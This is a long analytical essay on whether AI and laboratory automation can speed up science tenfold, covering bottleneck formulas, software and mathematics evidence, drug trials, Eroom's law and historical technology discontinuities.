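The team searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, for studies reporting speed-ups in biomedicine or related fields. The 20 figures they took from 16 publications fell into two clusters. Ordinary uses of AI and robots mostly gave less than a threefold speed-up. For example, a robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. Highly automated set-ups sped up physical tasks more than tenfold and cognitive tasks more than 50-fold. An AI system called PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours.

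Hebenstreit and colleagues chose two sets of factors from these clusters. They assume that current tools double the speed of both cognitive and physical tasks. For a future AI that does expert-level research with little or no supervision, they assume a speed-up of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. They call the higher factors conservative because some published figures are larger. But applying figures for single tasks to everything a biologist does is a large extrapolation.

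A large speedup in producing data can lead to a much smaller speedup in the whole project. One cloud laboratory claims to produce publication-quality data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months, but by its own account the average time to publication only halved, from 1.96 years to one.

### A three-year project

To turn the factors into project times, the team uses a simple formula:

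total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + incompressible time

One example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months cannot be shortened because they are spent waiting for something like cell growth.

With current tools, the cognitive work takes 12 months, the compressible laboratory work 4.5 months and the waiting 3 months. The total is 19.5 months, which makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. With the maximum factors, the cognitive work takes about a week and the compressible laboratory work 11 days, but the waiting still takes 3 months. The total is 3.6 months, which makes the project 10 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI and robots would not shorten the waiting, so the project can be at most 12 times as fast.

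In this example, AI speeds up the project more than one would expect from the slow-steps argument. If the cognitive work reached its maximum speed and the laboratory did not change, the project would run three times as fast and take 12.2 months. The best robots, without any AI help for the cognitive work, would make it only 1.3 times as fast.

This result depends on the assumption that three of the 12 months in the laboratory are incompressible. The next table changes only that number.

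| Incompressible months | Speed-up with current tools | Speed-up with maximum factors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 21 | 36 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3 |

Whether a project contains one month of waiting or six hardly matters with current tools, but it matters more than anything else with the maximum speedup factors. A laboratory that is twice as fast today therefore provides little evidence about whether it could ever be ten times as fast.

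### What eight biologists thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight researchers who had led studies published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Their projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example, and cognitive tasks had taken 73% of the time. At the maximum factors, a project like that could still run ten times as fast if it had no more than about six months of incompressible time.

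The biologists doubted the maximum speed-ups for the parts of science that depend most on judgement and physical work. All seven who answered thought a hundredfold speed-up in experimental design was an overestimate. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven of the eight about the 25-fold speed-up in running experiments. They were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork. Half found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for writing papers, and four of seven found it plausible for ethics approval.

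All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time, and another had to wait three months to see the effect of a treatment. Eight people are too few to represent biology, and the researchers showed them the published speed-ups before asking for their opinions, but they knew from experience where the time in a project goes.

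Their answers suggest a problem with the formula, which treats publication and ethics approval as thinking that AI can do a hundred times faster. Much of that time is spent waiting. In one study that the team cites, peer review took 17 weeks, but each reviewer spent only about six hours on a paper in each round, so a reviewer who worked a hundred times faster would save only about six hours per round. If four of the 24 cognitive months are waiting, and nobody shortens the wait, the maximum speed-up falls from 10 to 4.8.

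However, a journal's queue is much easier to shorten than the time a cell takes to grow. Journals could change their procedures, or scientists could publish without journals. AI might also reduce the biological waiting by replacing some experiments with simulations and by choosing experiments so well that a project needs fewer. Hebenstreit and colleagues left these two effects out of the formula because they are so hard to predict.

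### When one input is scarce

The formula for project time describes one project at a time. Economists ask a related question about a whole laboratory or field, which is how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They often use this equation:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, C is cognitive work, E is the number of experiments, and a is the weight on cognitive work. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. It is easier to interpret when converted to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, cognitive work can largely replace experiments, but if it is below 1, research needs both.

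If a is 0.5 and ρ is −1, the equation becomes Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/E). When both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. Ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount of cognitive work can raise it above 2, because the 0.5/E term doesn't change. Cunningham and colleagues' formula for two parts whose costs add up has the same limit for the same reason.

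The ceiling depends heavily on σ. The table keeps a at 0.5 and the number of experiments at its starting level.

| σ | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | With 100 times | With unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Two people who agree about everything AI can do could still expect very different gains from a datacenter full of geniuses. One who believes σ is 0.5 will expect very little, while one who believes it is 1 will expect a tenfold gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking. σ could also change, since a good simulation of a cell would raise it by letting thinking replace some experiments.

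Economists call this the "weak link" problem, because the weakest part of a process limits the whole. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the idea to work by Michael Kremer in 1993 and Charles Jones in 2011. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in 2019 and showed that completely automating some tasks brings only a finite gain if the remaining tasks are complements (an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1). Charles Jones returned to the subject in 2026, as did Jones and Tonetti.

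A field can raise this ceiling by paying for more experiments, and ten times as many experiments raise it tenfold. The twelvefold limit on the three-year project is fixed, because no amount of money removes the three months of waiting.

### Many projects at once

The usual reply to the slow-steps argument is that more laboratories can keep raising throughput even if latency stays fixed.

Laboratory robots can already run far more experiments than a chemist without finishing any single one much sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. A chemist spending half a day on each would have needed 344 days, so the system was about 40 times as productive. But it averaged one batch every four and a half hours, which is about as long as a chemist would have taken to do one experiment.

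The reply depends on Amodei's premise that most major discoveries are independent. Suppose a field needs 100 discoveries and each takes a three-year project. If they are all independent, 100 laboratories can make them in three years. If they form ten chains of ten, with each discovery needed before the next can begin, ten laboratories take 30 years, and adding more would not shorten that.

Shortening each project also shortens a chain of projects. If each took 3.6 months, as in the maximum case, a chain of ten would take three years, and the three incompressible months in each project would account for two and a half of those years.

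A rich field could also start follow-up projects before it knows which one it will need. If a project has four possible outcomes, and researchers know in advance what they are, they could start a follow-up for each one alongside the project itself and keep the one that turns out to be relevant. Doing this for every second link in a chain of ten would halve the total time, to 15 years at the old speed, but it would take 25 projects instead of 10. Running three links at once would take 21 projects for every three links, since each of the four follow-ups would need four of its own. Cheap AI and cheap experiments would make the extra projects more affordable, but researchers still couldn't prepare follow-ups to results they hadn't foreseen.

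### Shortening the slow steps

Another reply is that steps called "incompressible" are often just steps that nobody has sped up yet. Niko McCarty argues this in detail in an essay for Asimov Press. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine part of molecular biology, can take up to a week, partly because biologists grow the DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions. McCarty suggests giving *E. coli* a smaller genome, which it could copy faster, or breeding it for speed. Biologists could also switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or find a way to copy genes without cells. He thinks such changes could save a day or two per experiment.

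Growing one bacterium into a billion takes 30 doublings, which is 10 hours for *E. coli* and under 5 for *Vibrio*. The difference doesn't help a biologist who leaves the culture overnight, but a robot can start the next step during the night and save five hours, so faster organisms are more useful to an automated laboratory. Human cells, however, divide only about once a day, so the same 30 doublings would take a month.

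Shortening the slow steps also becomes more valuable as everything else gets faster. Halving the three incompressible months in the 36-month project would shorten it by only 4% today. In the maximum case, it would cut the project by 42%, from 3.6 months to 2.1, and raise the ceiling on the speedup from 12-fold to 24-fold. As AI improves, laboratories will have much stronger reasons to look for faster organisms and quicker tests.

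Some of McCarty's proposals would instead increase the number of experiments. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. At that price, the gene for a protein of 1,000 amino acids, which is 3,000 letters long, costs about $300. If the price fell a further hundredfold, the gene would cost about $3, and laboratories could test far more of the designs that AI generates.

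Better measurements could reduce the number of experiments that biologists need. McCarty describes two methods that partly remove the need to kill a cell to measure its contents. One, Live-seq, draws a tiny amount of fluid out of a living cell and reads the RNA in it. In the other, the cell packages RNA and exports it.

McCarty doesn't claim that removing these bottlenecks will be quick. Many experiments fail to replicate, and finding out why is slow. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, took six months to discover that one project was failing because a rubber gasket was leaking a chemical into the cell cultures. A robot would have to notice an oily film in a dish to catch such a fault. McCarty also thinks biologists could remove most of the bottlenecks without AI, although probably more slowly. He leaves out animal testing and clinical trials, where the waits are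 longest.

Some delays come from planning and shipping rather than biology. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an AI-guided protein project that took six months, including time for shipping materials. The researchers thought that better planning could have cut this to two months, and that running continuously could cut it to one or two weeks. For work on proteins and microbes, then, the time that can't be cut may be quite short.

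### Software, where nothing has to grow

Software development is a good place to see whether slow steps still matter in work without cell cultures. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone on assigned tasks. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

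| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Part of the steep drop at the top of the table may be because AI writes longer code than people do. The drop from pull requests to projects is stronger evidence that slow steps limit the whole project, because the tools in the study could produce pull requests but had no direct role in the later stages. People still had to review the code, decide what to build and prepare it for release.

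The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means extra code adds little without extra review. The gain shrank again once the software reached the public. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

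The developers chose whether to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, although the researchers matched similar people. Counting releases also misses any improvement in their content, and the study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. The estimate of 0.25 describes a period when people did nearly all of the final steps. In the researchers' model, a tool that helps late in the process raises final output more than an equally powerful tool early on, so AI that could reliably review and release code might have a much larger effect.

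Even so, the result suggests that waiting for cells is not the only thing keeping AI from a tenfold speed-up. Software development involves almost no waiting that can't be shortened, yet releases rose only 30% when activity nearly tripled.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics needs no experiments or customers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, most of them written by a model that it had not released. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

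Checking the manuscripts has taken much longer than producing them. Some came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that 42% of the main results had one. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs after the release, which may explain the difference.

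Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them that also affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that have no Lean version, which are the majority.

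Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company said its model found the solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 formalising and verifying it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper.

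AI is now shortening the checking as well. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could verify. By November, the company said it could do this in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. Quanta Magazine also describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. He first claimed it in 2013, it grew to more than 500 pages, and it was formally verified in November 2026. This is good evidence that a slow step can quickly become much faster when the work is entirely reasoning.

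Understanding the proofs is still slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. This matters because mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can use on other problems. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof of a later result, on the equations behind particle physics, while five physicists decide whether they believe it.

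If most of the October results hold up, mathematicians will have gained answers to hundreds of open questions at once, which looks much more like a jump than anything autonomous laboratories have produced. Other AI systems may be able to build on those answers before people understand them, if the proofs are formally verified in a system such as Lean. Biologists have no comparable way to confirm that a compound protects brain cells.

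## Whether faster laboratories produce medicines faster

A drug company has to give a compound to patients to find out whether it helps them. About nine in ten drugs tested in people fail, even though each looked promising in the laboratory. Medicines are therefore the hardest test of Amodei's forecast. Between 1950 and 2010, laboratory tools improved enormously, but drug companies got fewer and fewer new medicines for each dollar they spent.

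### From target to approval

A project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on the target, improve the best ones, and test them in cells and animals. The company then runs trials in people. Phase I checks safety and dose in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests whether the benefit holds up in many more patients. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence.

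Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), puts the success rate at about 10% for drugs entering trials and 57.8% for those in Phase III. At those rates, roughly 17 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach Phase III and 10 reach the market. About 83 fail in the first two phases and 7 in the third. Slightly more would reach Phase III if regulators rejected some drugs afterwards.

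Drug development has been getting slower. Deloitte's *Seeds of change* reports that the average development time at 15 large companies rose from 6.15 years in 2014 to 7.14 years in 2020.

Most of the money spent on developing a drug goes on trials. In The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which estimates that the work before human trials costs about $11.8 million per drug, or 7% of the total. A Phase III trial costs about $90 million. These figures leave out the cost of drugs that fail. If ten drugs enter trials for each one approved, and fewer than two of them reach Phase III, the cost per approved drug is about $118 million for the work before trials and $156 million for Phase III. Cheaper laboratory work would therefore save much more than one would expect from the 7% share, though less than cheaper trials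 would.

More candidates are useful only if somebody can afford to test them. Ben Liu runs Formation Bio, which tries to make trials more efficient. He recalls offering a promising drug to a large company and hearing that it already had more good drugs than it could pay to develop. An investor replies that large companies clearly still want new drugs, because they have spent over $1 trillion on mergers and acquisitions since 2010. Both may be right, because a company can have more candidates than it can afford to develop and still have too few that it believes in.

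### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, falling roughly a hundredfold overall. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while research spending kept growing.

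Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes:

- New drugs have to improve on old ones that are often good and cheap, which they call the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators have demanded more evidence after each drug scandal, starting with thalidomide in the 1960s.
- Companies got used to solving problems by adding money and people.
- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in people.

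Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, gives most weight to the growing stock of good old drugs. Once a patent expires, the price often falls by about 90%, but the drug works as well as ever. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and over 90% today. This leaves companies little reason to work on diseases that already have good treatments, so they move to harder ones, such as advanced Alzheimer's. This differs from the harder-ideas argument, because Scannell thinks ideas for treating these diseases are still easy to come up with, but it is difficult to find out which ones are any good.

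Mass screening is the closest precedent for autonomous laboratories. In combinatorial chemistry, chemists join a set of building blocks in many combinations. During the 1980s and 1990s, this raised the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. In high-throughput screening, robots test huge collections of compounds against a target, and the cost has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that drugs nevertheless became more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s.

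Scannell gives one reason in his interview with Pablo Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. Companies first selected compounds that bound tightly to a single protein, and found out that many of them were bad in other ways only when it was too late to fix them. James Black's team had worked very differently on stomach-acid drugs in the early 1970s. They tested some compounds in live animals, where they could measure acid production, side effects and how the body handled the drug at the same time. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but the team learned a lot from it.

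This history shows that one step can become hundreds of times more productive while the whole process becomes less productive. Mass screening may still have helped, because productivity might have fallen even faster without it as companies took on harder diseases.

People disagree about whether the trend has continued. The investor at The Century of Biology writes that Eroom's law has steadily continued, and cites Scannell. But Scannell told Lubroth that approvals per dollar have been roughly flat since 2010. Deloitte's figures seem to support the investor, since the average cost of developing a drug rose from $1.327 billion in 2013 to $2.442 billion in 2020. However, they cover only 15 large companies, and Scannell warns that samples of well-known companies tend to show a decline even if the industry as a whole is stable. Companies become well known after a success, and their later results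 usually fall back toward the average.

If Scannell is right, drug development has already had a change of rate, because new drug approvals per dollar fell by about 7% a year and then stopped falling. If the old trend had continued to 2026, a dollar would now buy less than a third as many new drugs as in 2010. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the change came too early. Scannell credits genetics, which has helped researchers match drugs to patients who share a simple genetic fault. Many of these patients have rare diseases, so the average new drug now helps fewer people, and approvals per dollar overstate how much patients have gained.

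Drug approvals have not risen sharply yet. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 by 9 October, a pace that would give about 60 for the full year. The recent norm is about 50 a year, and chance alone moves a count of that size by about 7 in either direction.

### Better tests and faster tests

Scannell and Bosley explain the decline with a simple model of how companies choose drugs. A laboratory test gives each compound a score, and the compound also has a true value in patients, which nobody knows yet. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks compounds exactly as patients would, and 0 means that its ranking is worthless. If the company develops only compounds that score above a threshold *y*, and a compound needs a true value above *r* to succeed, then

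chance of success = P(value ≥ *r* and score ≥ *y*) ÷ P(score ≥ *y*)

Screening more compounds lets the company set a higher threshold. Suppose that 1% of the compounds in a collection would work in patients, and that scores and true values both follow a bell curve. The table shows the chance that a selected compound works.

| Correlation between test and patients | Company selects the top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
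|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

A company whose test has a correlation of 0.5 raises its chance of success from 23% to 34% by screening ten times as many compounds. It would do slightly better by screening the original number with a test whose correlation is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.2, screening a hundred times as many compounds raises the chance only from 5% to 7%, because the highest scores mostly reflect quirks of the test. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many compounds, and in some cases it could match screening a hundred times as many.

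The same model gives a rough estimate of what autonomous laboratories could contribute. Their median acceleration factor is 6. If a laboratory used that speed-up to screen six times as many compounds, with a correlation of 0.4, its chance of success would rise from 14% to about 19%. This gain is useful but modest for a sixfold speed-up.

One good test works better than several mediocre tests in a row. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 yields one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 yield one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 yield one for every 70. The single test also lets fewer bad drugs through.

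The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure predictive validity precisely. To do so, a company would have to give patients a large number of compounds, including many that had failed in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley suspect that average validity has fallen because good tests fall out of use once they have produced effective drugs. Animal tests for infections and high blood pressure, for example, led to drugs that became cheap generics, which removed the incentive to look for more. Researchers are left with the diseases for which the tests are bad. This explanation fits the history well, but it is still a hypothesis.

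There is better evidence that companies can improve their choice of drugs. According to The Century of Biology, drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed if human genetics supports their mechanism. AI might bring a similar gain if it learned from good human data. Scannell told Lubroth that he is enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology and then use AI to get more out of it. He is scathing about companies that choose the test that is easiest to automate, because AI trained on a bad test will only produce wrong answers faster.

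Regulators have started to consider AI tests of this kind. Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that the FDA has accepted a letter of intent for a digital liver model that predicts whether a drug will damage the liver. The model is the first computer-based tool to enter the FDA's qualification process and has passed the first of three stages.

Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of medicines produced by the same number of trials, but it wouldn't by itself make any trial shorter.

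### Could trials take a year?

Amodei thinks better drugs would shorten trials too. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect the benefit. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that trials would take about a year once AI designs better drugs.

Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with how long it takes. A company confident in its drug still has to recruit patients, ship samples, satisfy regulators and wait to see how the disease progresses.

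Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in older women. Researchers can reproduce the disease in rats by removing their ovaries, and the rats' response to a drug predicts the human response unusually well. As a result, 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet companies have mostly abandoned the field, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

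The reason is the cost of proving that a drug prevents fractures. Even patients at high risk seldom break a bone, so a Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. At the same price per trial, the higher success rate cuts the cost of each successful trial by about 31%, which evidently isn't enough to attract investors.

This is strong evidence that reliable laboratory models don't automatically make trials short. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because a drug that is very likely to work may still have only a small benefit. The size of the benefit greatly affects how many patients a trial needs. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year. The table shows how many patients a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5% significance level.

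| Share of fractures the drug prevents | Patients in a one-year trial | Patients in a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14,600 | 4,700 |
| 60% | 3,000 | 970 |
| 90% | 1,050 | 340 |

If a drug prevents 90% of fractures, a one-year trial with about 1,050 patients could show that it works. That is far fewer patients than a three-year trial of a weak drug needs, so Amodei is right about the statistics. But if the comparison group already takes a drug that halves fractures, the trial needs about 2,100 patients, twice as many. Better existing treatments therefore make it harder to show quickly that even an excellent new drug works.

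Side effects also take just as long to detect when a drug's benefit is large. A trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If the harm takes five years to appear, a one-year trial will miss it however many patients it enrolls. Regulators could approve a very effective drug early and watch for such harms afterwards, which would make sense for a drug that treats a deadly cancer but much less for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

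A commenter on Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, objects that Amodei has far more capable AI in mind. Such AI might test its drugs on laboratory-grown organs that predict human results with 99% certainty. The commenter thinks nobody would insist on 15 years of follow-up if every patient in a trial were perfectly healthy within months. That seems plausible for people who are already ill. It doesn't work for prevention, because patients who feel well at the start will probably still feel well a few months later, whether or not the drug does anything. Ageing is the extreme case, and Teslo notes that testing whether a drug extends life could take decades.

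She also doubts that AI can get close to certainty without much more data from people. Today it learns mostly from data on cells and animals, and better data would have to come from trials. She thinks small early trials matter most here because researchers can finish them fairly quickly and use the results to improve the next drug.

Researchers can shorten a trial by using a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes early and predicts the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, they could measure bone density instead of counting fractures. Shorter trials can also attract much more investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that short-term measures supported about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment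 to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

AI could help find such measures, but someone still has to show that they predict the real outcome. The effort to get regulators to accept bone density took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, a slow and opaque approval process, and the lack of any reward for the company that does the work, since its competitors can use the measure too. Accepting a measure too soon is also risky, because a drug that improves it without helping patients will look like a success in a short trial.

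In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. Trials in the United States usually also require an application to the FDA. Teslo says that Australian trials start about twice as fast, though her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry. Amodei also wants reform, but Transformer points out that he wants regulators to demand less of drugs that clearly work, whereas Teslo wants more early trials and wants them sooner. Both want better endpoints.

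Approval, the last step, has already become much faster for some drugs. The FDA approved daraxonrasib, a cancer drug, 40 days after the company applied, according to BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026). Filing for approval usually takes 1 to 1.5 years, by The Century of Biology's estimate. Saving most of a year is valuable to patients who are waiting, but it doesn't shorten the years of trials before the application.

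Together, all these reforms could bring very large gains. In a thought experiment, the investor at The Century of Biology imagines trials that cost a tenth as much, with many running five times faster because of new surrogate endpoints, and asks whether approvals could rise from about 50 a year to 500. So far, though, trial costs have been rising. George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, says a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the firm started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000.

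### The record of AI-designed drugs

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a vendor's review. Whether this is true depends partly on the definition of "AI-designed", which can mean that software chose the target, designed the molecule, or only helped chemists decide which molecules to make. Scannell notes that people now use the term AI for computational methods that drug companies have relied on for decades, so on a loose enough definition, AI-assisted drugs have been on the market for years.

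The definition also affects which candidate is in the lead. IntuitionLabs gives first place to Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which has reached Phase III. But Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has already succeeded in Phase III. Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* describes it as the product of AI-guided discovery and reports that it met its goals in two studies. According to AIgazine, about half of the patients had nearly clear skin after 16 weeks, and about 30% had completely clear skin. The pill beat both a placebo and apremilast, an older drug. Takeda planned to apply for American approval in 2026.

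Zasocitinib is a success, and it fits Teslo's argument well. Doctors can see whether psoriasis has improved within weeks, so the company didn't have to wait years to count fractures or deaths. She expects investment to go to diseases where trials give quick, clear results, and AI-designed drugs for such diseases will probably reach the market first. Their trials may look impressively short even if AI did nothing to shorten them.

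One success is also weak evidence that AI picks better drugs, because about 58% of all drugs in Phase III succeed. The investor at The Century of Biology believes that AI companies are already developing drugs faster and with greater clinical success, but acknowledges that these companies choose the AI label themselves. A company could easily claim the label for a drug that succeeds and drop it for one that fails.

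To make a fair count, researchers would have to fix the definition before seeing the results and follow every drug from its first trial to approval or failure. If AI doubled the overall success rate from 10% to 20%, they would need complete results for about 85 drugs to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At Deloitte's average of about seven years per drug, results for a group that entered trials in 2026 would be available around 2033. An improvement in early-stage success would be visible sooner, but Phase I mainly tests safety, so a drug can easily pass it without having any effect on the disease.

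## What earlier leaps in tools did to the pace of science

It will take years to see how AI-designed drugs perform in trials, but the effects of many older inventions are already known. Their history can show how often a technology breaks a trend, and whether a sudden improvement in a research tool speeds up the research that depends on it.

### How often technologies break trends

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed to have advanced abruptly, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Its researchers drew on their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from outsiders, some of whom were responding to a bounty. For each technology, they chose measures with usable historical data and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate any jump represented.

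AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump equal to ten years of progress in 20 of them, and at least one equal to a hundred years in 15. These counts are from the latest dated version of its page, from March 2021. In an earlier version, they were 17 and 13.

The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 jumps worth ten years or more to be robust, meaning that they clearly departed from the old trend. Of those 20, 14 were worth a century. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, produced all 14. These jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%.

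The share of all technologies with such a jump in their history is probably lower than a third, because AI Impacts asked for dramatic examples. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trends contain a jump. A search like this might find 30 of those 50, along with 70 others that only sounded dramatic. In that sample, 30% of trends would contain a jump, compared with 5% of all trends. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. It also studied some trends for only short periods, so it may have missed jumps in those.

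*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong essay, gives a lower figure. It classifies 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%, as having had a big discontinuity. If a stricter check confirmed a third of those, the share would be 8%.

The kind of measure makes a large difference. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely each measure reflects the technology's purpose.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a ten-year jump | With a hundred-year jump | Ten-year jumps per trend |
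|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature, such as the intensity of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Features jump more easily because one determined person can push a feature to an extreme without making anything more useful. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to roughly 400 years of progress at the earlier rate. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the ship ran at a loss for years and apparently never filled its holds. The number of experiments a laboratory runs is a feature, while the number of patients it helps is much closer to its purpose. The groups in the table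 are small, but they suggest that breaks will be more common in the number of experiments than in the number of patients helped.

Amodei's tenfold speed-up would be a change of rate rather than a jump, because each yearly reading would come only nine years early. So the more relevant figure is how often the rate of progress changed. Grace found relatively sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

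One example from science is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. A new family of materials raised the highest working temperature from around 30 kelvin in 1986 to over 90 in 1987, a gain that would have taken about 140 years at the earlier rate. The rate of progress rose at the same time, from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. However, AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress in the performance of particle accelerators, even though physicists changed their designs many times. It also found none in chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

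### The bomb and penicillin

Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in the collection. Over about a thousand years, chemists raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from half that of TNT to twice it. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Those 11 further doublings would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts, using the full data, estimates about 7,000 years.

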